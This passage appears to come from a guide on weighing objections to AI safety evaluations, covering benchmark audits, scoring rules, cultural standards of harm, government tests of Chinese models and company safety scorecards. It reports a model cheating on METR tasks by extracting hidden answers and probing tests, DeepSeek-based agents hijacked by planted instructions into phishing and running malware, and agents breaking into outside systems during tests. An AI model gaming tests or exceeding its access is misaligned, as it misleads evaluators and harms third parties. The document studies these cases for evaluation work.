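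More runs on the same network would narrow the margin of error for that network only. How well AISI can judge whether the model could break into other networks depends on how many different networks it tests. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR updates with its latest measurements, shows how much a model's results can differ between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

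METR runs each task six times, so ten tasks produce 60 results. But if a model always passes some tasks and always fails others, those 60 results provide little more information about its general ability than ten would. An evaluator who treats all 60 as independent when calculating the margin of error will make the finding look more certain than it is.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* found that benchmarks typically give a single figure with no margin of error. A developer can usually calculate the margin from the number of trials, and an objection that includes this calculation is more useful than a complaint that the sample was "too small".

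### OpenAI's audits of coding tests

To show that a test item is faulty, a developer has to present the item itself. OpenAI did this in 2026 when it audited two widely used coding benchmarks. The benchmarks measure ability rather than safety, but OpenAI uses such results in its safety decisions, and the audits are examples of good evidence for this kind of objection.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, after three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems.

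For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's problems. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults. In 35.5%, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description, so a working solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. For example, one problem's tests covered three bugs when its description covered only one.

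These examples are convincing because other programmers can look up the problems and check them. A general claim that many of the questions are unfair would have been much weaker.

However, the 59.4% covers only the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3, one of its models, had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. The audit found faults in about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI did not audit the other 362, which may also contain faults.

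An audit of problems that a model failed is also more likely to find tests that reject correct solutions, which make scores too low, than tests that accept wrong ones, which make scores too high. A random sample of all 500 problems would have given a fairer estimate of both faults.

A model that scores 80.9%, the highest result OpenAI mentions, has solved about 404 of the 500 problems. If none of those 404 is among the 82 faulty problems, the model solved about 97% of the remaining 418. But models sometimes solve problems that look nearly impossible. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, and its written reasoning on one showed that it knew a detail from the software's release notes. If 31 of the 404 solved problems were faulty, the model's score on the remaining 418 would be about 89%.

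Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. This is called contamination, and it makes scores too high. So the benchmark had some faults that raised scores and others that lowered them, and we can't tell from the audit what any model would have scored without them.

### The audit of the replacement

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents examined those 286 in depth, and a researcher made the final decision on each, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

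The difference between 200 and 249 shows how much the result depends on who decides what counts as broken. Both reviews also left out the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so neither would have found any broken tasks the filter missed.

A developer can't add 30 points to its SWE-bench Pro score on the grounds that 30% of the tasks are broken, because its model may already have passed some of them. The top score was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105. The faults therefore can't all have made their tasks impossible. Some tests checked too little and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

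OpenAI was auditing tests of its own products and had a commercial interest in finding that its models' failures were the tests' fault. But it also reported faults that had inflated its scores, including contamination in its own models, and admitted that its earlier selection and later recommendation were both mistaken. There is also some outside support, as The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June.

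A developer that disputes a safety benchmark could follow the same method by listing the faulty items, explaining what is wrong with each, and giving the score with and without them. To avoid a one-sided audit, it should also have reviewers check items its model passed, ideally without telling them which ones those are.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

The result can depend on the scoring rule even when the test items are sound and everyone agrees on what the model did. For example, METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which a model would succeed half the time. METR calculates it by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, but first it has to decide how to score runs in which the model cheated.

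Excluding such successes had already cut METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 from about 13 hours to about 6. The effect was far larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR (2026) had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it used tricks in its trial submissions to find out what the hidden tests checked.

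| How METR treats a run with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

In an invented example, a model attempts a long task ten times. It solves the task honestly four times, fails three times and cheats three times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator drops the cheating runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the first figure is below 50%, so whether the task falls within the model's time horizon depends on how the evaluator counts cheating.

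Counting cheating as failure keeps a model from getting credit for work it didn't do, but it may understate ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to complete the task without cheating. Dropping the runs skews the result if models cheat mostly on tasks they find hard, because the remaining tasks are easier. In this case it also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

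Counting cheating as success gives the least plausible estimate of an agent's ability to do software work, because an employer wants a working program, not a way past the tests. But if a security team wants to know whether an agent can get round its controls, the ability to cheat may be exactly what it needs to measure.

The 270-hour estimate is also weak because METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons that long. METR warns against trusting any value above 16 hours. If a model succeeds at nearly all of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% somewhere beyond them, and the exact point is mostly guesswork.

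### Why METR was right to publish all three

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares METR's 11.3-hour figure for GPT-5.6 Sol to the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. If METR had published only that figure, readers would have thought GPT-5.6 Sol was an ordinary model for its time, and if it had published only the 270-hour figure, they would have thought AI had made an enormous leap. Either way, critics could have objected that METR chose the rule to suit its conclusion.

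With all three figures, readers can see that the answer depends mainly on how METR treats cheating, and can use the rule that fits their own question. Reporting all three also stops a developer from choosing a rule after seeing the results. A developer would prefer the highest figure if it wanted to advertise its model's ability, or the lowest if it wanted to avoid stricter safety rules. METR did have a standard rule, which prevents it from choosing its main figure afterwards. OpenAI also recommends that evaluators report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on those decisions.

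METR considers none of the three published figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

The cheating is also a finding in its own right. METR notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a developer could ask for a rerun with clearer instructions. If the developer instead argues that cheating should count as failure, that would lower the estimate of the model's ability, but the model still broke the rules of the test.

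## Checking whose standard of harm is applied

A developer may accept the test, the grading and the arithmetic but object to the rule for deciding which replies are harmful. It might say that the evaluator applied American values to a product people use worldwide. There is usually some truth in this, since every safety test relies on somebody's view of harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* recommends that benchmark makers state whose values they used, such as those of experts, policymakers or affected communities. Of the 210 benchmarks it reviewed, only 38% explicitly based their definitions or measures on an established framework, an outside regulation or a societal standard.

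### Four reasons why standards differ

| What differs | Example | Who or what can help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Language and dialect | A grader mistakes a friendly phrase in an unfamiliar dialect for an insult | People who speak the dialect |
| Local meaning | The number 88 is lucky in China, but neo-Nazis in Germany use it as a code for "Heil Hitler" | People who live there |
| Law | Insulting the king is a crime in Thailand | The statute, and where the user is |
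| Values | People disagree about whether a chatbot should mock a religion | Ratings from the groups concerned |

If a grader misreads a dialect or a local meaning, a better-informed grader can correct the mistake. But people who understand a reply in the same way may still disagree about it because their values differ. Developers may describe both problems as cultural differences, so it helps to ask which replies they dispute and what they think the evaluator got wrong about each.

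Differences in law are harder to judge because the user's location matters. The Gold Report's *The Surprising Way China's Censorship Is Shaping American AI* describes a study by Meta's independent Oversight Board in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote protest flyers criticising President Trump and King Charles III but refused to write them about China's Xi Jinping and Thailand's king, citing safety concerns. Nicolas Suzor, who led the study, attributes such refusals to a safety feature meant to protect users in countries where criticising the head of state can lead to jail, and to companies paying too little attention to the problem. The safety feature makes sense for a user in Bangkok but much less for a Thai exile in London, so an evaluator can't judge whether the refusal was right without specifying where the user is.

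### Dialect and language

In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues examined several widely used collections of tweets that people had labelled for hate speech and offensive language. Tweets with features of African American English were more likely to be labelled hateful or offensive. Classifiers trained on these collections learned the same pattern, and were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive.

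Sap and colleagues also told some graders a tweet's dialect or its author's likely race. These graders were less likely to call the tweet offensive than graders who saw only the text. Since the tweets were the same, part of the original result probably came from misreading. But the extra information may also have made some graders reluctant to call anything offensive, so the lower rate isn't necessarily right.

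If a grader misreads a dialect, it will overstate how often a chatbot that writes in that dialect is offensive. A developer could fairly object to the score. But if the developer uses a similar classifier as a filter in its product, it probably needs to fix the same mistake there, because the filter is likely blocking harmless messages from people who speak that dialect.

Much of the evidence about safety tests comes from tests in English. Desai and colleagues, for example, excluded benchmarks that did not use English or Latin characters, because including them would have limited which models they could test. Their finding that safety benchmarks often disagree is therefore weak evidence about tests in Chinese or Arabic.

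Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran a red-teaming exercise in late 2024 and reported the results in 2025. Participants from nine Asian countries tried to make four models express stereotypes, in English and in their own languages. Most of the successful attempts were in the regional languages, but that count isn't a failure rate, because it depends partly on how many attempts participants made in each language. The exercise's main advantage was that participants knew the stereotypes common in their own countries, which a team in London or San Francisco might never have thought to test.

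### What rater studies found

People who share a language and a country still disagree about harm. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) measured this disagreement using 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for balanced numbers across age and ethnic groups, and removed 19 for careless work. The remaining 104 rated every conversation, whereas most annotation projects use three to five raters for each one. The raters answered questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A rater who answered "yes" to any of them was counted as judging the conversation unsafe.

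A safety expert at Google also labelled each conversation, and five others checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority verdict in 34% of cases. In 30% (about 105 conversations) the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4% (about 14) it was the other way round. An evaluator who used the expert labels would therefore report about 91 more unsafe conversations, or 26 percentage points more, than one who used the crowd's verdicts on the same chatbot replies.

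Either side could be right about those 105 conversations. The experts write the guidelines for such ratings, so they may notice violations that other people miss, or they may be enforcing company rules that the public doesn't share. The conversations were also deliberately provocative, so people would probably agree more often about ordinary chats.

Some apparent disagreement between groups is due to chance. Suppose a third of all possible raters would call a certain reply unsafe. A panel of three picked at random will have a majority for "unsafe" about 26% of the time, and a panel of five about 21% of the time. If an American panel of three and an Indian panel of three reach different verdicts on one reply, the developer can't conclude that Americans and Indians have different values.

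A group's view is also hard to describe. In the DICES study, the 22 Latine raters agreed with each other more than any other ethnic group did by one measure, but the 25 white raters agreed most by two others. Aroyo and colleagues treat demographic categories as stand-ins for experiences that are hard to measure directly, and warn that they can't fully separate sincere disagreement from careless rating or badly designed questions.

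*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) extended this kind of research from text to AI-generated images. On bias, Black raters' judgements were closer to those of raters applying a safety policy. So experts and a group that often experiences the harm may agree with each other and disagree with most other people, which is one possible explanation for the 30% in the earlier study. But the researchers did not collect demographic data on the policy raters, so they can't say how much of the difference comes from expertise and how much from background.

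Raters can also agree that one reply is worse than another but disagree about how bad a reply must be before they call it unsafe. A yes-or-no question hides this difference, while a severity scale would show that the raters differ only about the threshold. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) looks at how raters respond to severity.

### How an average can outvote the people harmed

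If a developer or evaluator answers a charge of cultural bias by recruiting raters from many groups and taking the majority view, the majority can outvote the people a reply harms. Suppose a chatbot repeats a slur that targets one ethnic group, and the evaluator recruits 20 raters from that group and 20 from each of four others. In the targeted group, 18 raters call the reply harmful, compared with 6 in each of the other groups. In total, 42 of the 100 raters call it harmful, so the reply passes as safe.

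The pool in this example is perfectly balanced, so better recruitment would not solve the problem. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines the problem at the boundary between hateful and merely offensive posts in HateXplain, a hate speech dataset. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* makes the same point about safety benchmarks, and argues that disagreement between demographic groups reveals whose values a benchmark favours. It cites a study by Ali and colleagues in which women rated the same replies as more toxic than men did. Conservative participants saw more emotional awareness in the replies than liberal participants did, and Black participants saw more than white participants did, so political and demographic groups don't always divide as expected.

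However, the minority isn't always right. A religious group might call any criticism of its beliefs harmful, and an evaluator who always sided with the most offended group would fail models for ordinary discussion. It seems reasonable to give a group's view more weight when the reply insults or threatens its members than when the group wants to limit what others may read. An evaluator who does this should say so, because it is a value judgment that can't be derived from the ratings.

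### China's official content test

Governments also set standards of harm. Investor.bg's *Китайските AI чатботове цензурират политически чувствителни въпроси*, a Bulgarian news report, describes Chinese rules from 2023 that require AI companies to respect "core socialist values". The rules ban content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or damages the nation's image.

In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee published a test based on such requirements, which has since become a national standard. Developers must write at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. Some would be familiar in any country, such as discrimination and privacy violations, while others are political, such as subversion of state power. Developers put at least 1,000 of the questions to their model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

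The standard also requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. The second sample includes questions about China's political system and history, so to pass, a model has to give acceptable answers about politics rather than refuse to discuss it.

This test is well designed in some ways, with published thresholds and checks for over-refusal, which many Western benchmarks lack. Its defenders can also say that other countries restrict political speech, as Germany does with Holocaust denial. The main objection is that the test treats protecting users from harm and protecting the government from criticism as the same thing. A buyer in another country can't tell from a high pass rate how much of the score comes from each.

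### The US evaluation of DeepSeek

The US government has a test that penalises some answers that China's rules encourage. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a comparison of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. One measure was how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives that CAISI considered inaccurate or misleading. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many of these narratives as the American models did.

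*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. V3.1's rate was therefore about twice the American rate in English and four to six times that rate in Chinese. A headline figure of "four times" reflects a real difference, but an English-speaking customer of V3.1 would encounter a smaller one.

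CAISI has since tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a larger set of questions. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model agreed with about 26% of CCP talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. Because the questions changed, these figures can't be compared with the earlier DeepSeek scores. NIST calls this a censorship result, but the test measures agreement with talking points, so a model that refused every political question would be heavily censored and might still get a low score.

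The case for CAISI's test is that Chinese law pushes developers towards official positions, so users elsewhere have good reason to want to know how far the models follow them. CAISI also asked American models the same questions, so readers can compare the results.

The test is open to objection because the evaluator belongs to a government competing with China. In the press release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and declared that American AI dominates. The test also covered only one government's narratives. It can show that DeepSeek's models repeat Beijing's claims more often, but not whether American models repeat Washington's. A fairer comparison would score every model on misleading claims from both governments.

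The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows* reports that neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba responded immediately when Reuters asked about an earlier American project to score Chinese models. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy did not address the project memo, but said that China was building a system of AI governance "with distinct national characteristics". In effect, he claimed that China may apply its own standard, which does not settle whether the models' answers are true.

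### Separating facts from values

The objection that CAISI imposed American values is stronger for some questions than for others. People can reasonably disagree about how much a state should limit protest in the name of stability. But *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps in China. An evaluator can check that factual claim without asking anyone about their values.

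A study in PNAS Nexus, which Investor.bg summarises, took this approach. The researchers asked Chinese and non-Chinese models more than 100 questions about state policy, and recorded refusals and inaccurate answers. DeepSeek's inaccuracy rate was 22%, while the highest rate among the non-Chinese models was 10%. Two other Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, had rates of 8%, no worse than some non-Chinese models. But a model can keep its inaccuracy rate low by refusing the most difficult questions.

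The researchers cautioned that state pressure doesn't explain every difference, because Chinese models may learn from texts that reflect China's culture and language. This matters if the evaluator claims to know why a model gave an answer, but much less to a user who wants to know whether the answer is true.

Other parts of the DeepSeek evaluation barely depend on values. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on the same model were, on average, 12 times more likely than those based on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. Phishing is a crime in China too, and Ticong reports that Huawei and Zhejiang University built their own version of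 a DeepSeek model to resist such attacks. DeepSeek could hardly object that these results depend on an American standard of harm, though it could dispute them on other grounds, such as the choice of technique.

CAISI ran the models on its own computers from DeepSeek's published files, so it did not test any filters in DeepSeek's app. The app could be safer than the test suggests if it filters out malicious requests, or more censored if it filters out political answers.

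A standard built into a model can also carry over into products that other companies make from it. MPF's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers building on Chinese models struggled to remove the party's official line. However, when researchers trained a new model on the output of the DeepSeek model that had denied the camps, the new model acknowledged them. The evaluator therefore has to test whether a product inherits the original model's political answers.

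### The same questions put to American models

Osmonbekov (2026, *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate*) reports that researchers found two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, also gave more Beijing-friendly answers to political questions in Chinese than in English. This is probably because state-run sources produce a large share of the Chinese text available for training. The difference could therefore arise without anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic intending it.

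Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, reports a broader test by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. Vals AI asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of sensitive questions in English, Russian, Spanish, simplified Chinese (used in mainland China) and traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan and Hong Kong). Most models were more favourable to China in simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, but the difference was much larger for the Chinese models. Telling a model that a company in the United States was using it generally made its answers less favourable to China.

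A Chinese developer can cite these results to argue that training data explains part of the gap, but they don't support the claim that it explains the whole gap, because the American models shifted much less. The results also show that a single score for a model's political lean is incomplete without the language and the setting.

Ozerov is unusually open about the standard behind the score. An answer counts as pro-China if it agrees with official positions, favours government authority, or describes the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". A developer could object that this definition combines different things, because a model that states a true official position gets the same mark as one that repeats propaganda. This is a better objection than complaining that the standard is Western, which Ozerov already says.

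Vals AI also lets readers choose how to score refusals. Suppose a model gives pro-China answers to 40% of questions, gives critical answers to 30% and refuses the other 30%. On a scale from −1 to +1, it scores 0.10 if a refusal counts as neutral, 0.14 if refusals are left out, and 0.40 if a refusal counts as pro-China. DeepSeek's latest model refuses many political questions, so this choice affects its score more than it affects the scores of models that nearly always answer.

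### When two fair standards can't both be met

People who share a value such as fairness can still apply conflicting standards. A well-known example is a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, compared the scores of several thousand defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the following two years. Among those who faced no new charges, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high risk score. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black people.

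Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a medium or high score meant nearly the same likelihood of a new charge for both groups. Its figures were also correct: 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with such scores were charged again within two years.

Alexandra Chouldechova, who also led the research on comparing red-teaming results described earlier, showed why the two standards conflict. Her argument uses four quantities. The base rate is the share of a group that reoffends, and precision is the share of flagged people who do. The miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the program fails to flag, and the false-positive rate is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom it flags anyway. They are related as follows:

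false-positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − miss rate)

Suppose the program has a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.35 in two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. The last two factors are the same for both groups, and their product is 0.667 × 0.65, or 0.433. The first factor is 1 for the first group and about 0.43 for the second, so their false-positive rates must be about 43% and 19%. The table shows this with 3,000 people in each group.

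| | Group with a base rate of 50% | Group with a base rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 1,500 | 900 |
| Of these, flagged | 975 | 585 |
| People who don't reoffend | 1,500 | 2,100 |
| Of these, flagged | 650 | 390 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 43% | 19% |

If the false-positive rates were made equal by also flagging 43% of the people in the second group who don't reoffend, and the program still missed 35% of those who do, its precision in that group would fall from 60% to 39%. Northpointe could then no longer say that a high score means the same for everyone.

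The same conflict can arise with a filter that blocks abusive messages in two languages. The developer may show that the same share of blocked messages is abusive in both languages (equal precision), while the evaluator shows that the filter blocks more than twice the share of harmless messages in one of them (a higher false-positive rate). Both findings are correct, but the false-positive rate matters more to users whose harmless messages are blocked, while precision matters more to a moderator who reviews blocked messages. A report that gives the base rate, precision and both error rates for each language lets readers apply either standard.

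A developer can't use this result to excuse every gap between groups. The formula assumes the labels are right. If graders misread a dialect, as in the study by Sap and colleagues, they overestimate its base rate of abuse, and the developer should correct the labels before discussing trade-offs. Similarly, new charges are an imperfect record of who reoffended, because they depend on whom the police arrest. A more accurate filter also reduces the conflict. With a precision of 0.9 and a miss rate of 0.1, the false-positive rates would be 10% and 4%.

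### Re-rating the disputed replies

When a developer says that local people would judge its model's replies differently, the evaluator can ask local people to judge them. A fair procedure would have five steps.

1. The developer lists the replies it disputes and says for each whether the problem is language, local meaning, law or values.
2. The evaluator recruits raters from the place concerned, including members of any group the replies could harm. They rate the disputed replies mixed in with others, some of which the original graders marked safe, without knowing which are in dispute.
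3. The evaluator reports the results for each group separately, with the number of raters.
4. It separates the replies that every group of raters condemns from those on which groups differ.
5. It publishes the threshold, meaning the share of raters who must object before a reply counts as harmful, and shows how the result changes under a different one.

Suppose the developer of the assistant in the self-harm test objects that five of the 12 replies marked dangerous were about fasting, an ordinary religious practice in the country where the developer sells it. The charity asks 40 people there to rate all 200 replies, and counts a reply as dangerous if more than half of the raters object to it.

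| | Number of replies |
|---|---|
| Dangerous according to both the original graders and the local raters | 10 |
| Dangerous according to the original graders only | 2 |
| Dangerous according to the local raters only | 1 |

The developer is right about two of the fasting replies. The other three went to users who had mentioned an eating disorder, and the local raters also considered these replies dangerous. The failure rate is 6% by the original standard, 5.5% by the local one, and 5% if the charity counts only replies that both groups condemn. The objection is partly correct, but the choice of standard makes little difference here.

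Reporting results by group could still change how the charity treats one of the two replies that the local raters accepted. Suppose eight of the ten raters who had recovered from an eating disorder objected to it, but only four of the other 30 did. With 12 objections from 40 raters, the reply passes by majority vote, even though most of the people best placed to recognise the danger objected. The charity should report this reply separately instead of counting it as safe.

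Local raters can't always speak freely. Someone in mainland China who labels an official position propaganda may be taking a risk, even in an anonymous survey. Surveying emigrants would avoid that problem, but they may differ politically from people who stayed. For questions about the Chinese government, checking factual claims is probably more reliable than polling.

### When the objection is sound

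An objection about local standards is more credible if the developer had a written standard for that place before the evaluation and can report how its model performs against it. Chinese developers, for example, can cite a detailed official test. A company that uses the same rules everywhere, and mentions cultural differences only after a bad result, has no other standard to offer. Such a company should at least be able to say which of the disputed replies would be acceptable and to whom.

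Even if a company has a written standard, it can't expect an evaluator to adopt it unless the company will defend it in public. Meta, for example, dropped its written permission for romantic chats with children after Reuters asked about it.

The objection also fails if local users reject the company's account of their values. A law shows what a government requires, which may differ from what the people living under it want, and the law has even less authority over people elsewhere. According to Ozerov, some models, including OpenAI's most recent image model, respond to routine tasks with official Chinese terms that imply Taiwan is part of China. A developer could defend this as compliance with Chinese law when the customer is in Beijing, but not as respect for local values when the customer is in Taipei.

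Developers can adapt their models to different countries. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) describes a Chinese model that has instructions to "avoid any political or sensitive topics" for countries such as Kenya and Belgium, but not for the United States. A company that does this has chosen a standard for each country, and an evaluator in Kenya can fairly ask why Kenyans get less political information than Americans.

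Evaluators also have to limit their claims to the standard they used. If all the raters were American, an evaluator can report that American raters found 12 of the 200 replies harmful. To report simply that 12 of the 200 replies were harmful, the evaluator needs either raters from elsewhere or a reason to think that people elsewhere would agree. That reason is easy to give for instructions on suicide, but for a joke about a politician, the evaluator would have to ask people elsewhere.

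## Checking scorecards that grade companies

A scorecard grades a company instead of a model, so the company is likely to object to the graders' choice of practices and the weight given to each. Readers can test the objection about weights by recalculating the grades with different ones.

### How the Summer 2026 index works

The Future of Life Institute collected evidence for its 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026 and grouped them into six domains:

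- Risk Assessment: how a company tests its models for dangerous abilities
- Current Harms: benchmark results, privacy, safety incidents and military use
- Safety Frameworks: published policies for managing catastrophic risks
- Existential Safety: plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities
- Governance and Accountability: legal structure and protection for whistleblowers
- Information Sharing: openness about models, risks and lobbying

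Outside reviewers gave letter grades in the domains they knew about. On the American scale, an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

| Company | Risk | Harms | Frameworks | Existential | Governance | Information | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 (C+) |
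| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 (F) |

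Since the previous edition, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. Reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, so it often can't tell whether a company has poor safety practices or just says little about them. It can't verify companies' claims and assumes that their official reports are truthful. It also acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements, and that the Current Harms domain probably understates real harm.

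The report gives OpenAI a C in the table but a C+ in the text. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the table appears to round down. OpenAI could fairly ask for a correction, but this wouldn't change its score or rank.

### What the companies replied

Mistral, a French company, gave the most detailed reply to the Summer 2026 edition. Many of its models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and modify them. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral said the index penalises this approach, because its customers decide how to deploy the models and can build in their own safety controls. Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA* reports that Mistral also thought the grading scheme was designed for closed models.

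This reply is reasoned because it names a cause that readers can check against the indicators, and it probably applies to a few of them. For example, one indicator measures whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once people have their own copy. But a safeguard that is easy to remove is a real risk, so a low mark on this indicator isn't necessarily unfair.

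Most of Mistral's low grades have little to do with open weights. An open-weight company can still protect whistleblowers. Mistral had also signed a 2024 commitment to publish a safety framework but had not published one. Boursorama points out that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai also release many open-weight models, yet all three ranked above Mistral. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reverses the order of DeepSeek and Z.ai but still places both above Mistral.

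The replies to the December 2025 edition gave readers nothing to check. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that Google DeepMind promised to "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities", a statement that would fit any grade. xAI sent Reuters what seemed to be an automatic reply, "Legacy media lies". The other six companies did not immediately respond. Their silence doesn't show that they accepted their grades, since they may have missed a reporter's deadline.

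### Published policy and actual conduct

The objection that a scorecard grades documents is partly correct, but the resulting score can be too low as well as too high, since a company can have good practices it hasn't published or ignore a good policy it has. The reviewers used evidence of conduct where they had it. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, for instance, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. With DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers.

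Because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, readers can compare the grades with the incidents of July to September 2026. At first sight, the grades seem to do badly, because the best-known incidents involved agents from the two top-ranked companies. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the out-of-bounds actions in AISI's cyber test. The Indian Express reported that Australia said an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health portal. If grades and incidents were unrelated, there would be a 1 in 36 chance that the two companies with the most incidents were also the top two of the nine graded.

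But the number of known incidents also depends on how many powerful agents a company runs and how carefully it looks for problems. For example, Anthropic found its models' break-ins at three organisations by searching its own transcripts. Suppose two companies each have ten such incidents. One searches its records and publishes eight, while the other never looks and publishes none, so the second appears safer. With only nine companies, we can't separate the effects of safety practices, capability and disclosure, especially since the companies with the best grades tend to have the most capable models and publish the most about them.

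The reviewers' comments may be more useful here than the grades. They noted that outside testers finished testing OpenAI's model only after broad internal use, and the institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use beforehand. The Hugging Face breach, which came from a non-public test, makes this advice look sensible. But the advice was one of 30 recommendations, and those for Anthropic did not mention containing agents during tests. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use, so reviewers could not make the same criticism of its rivals.

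### The graders' priorities

The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and Axios notes that several reviewers are prominent researchers and advocates who share its concerns. Existential Safety makes up a sixth of the overall grade, although the institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover it. A company that thinks present harms matter more could reasonably choose different domains.

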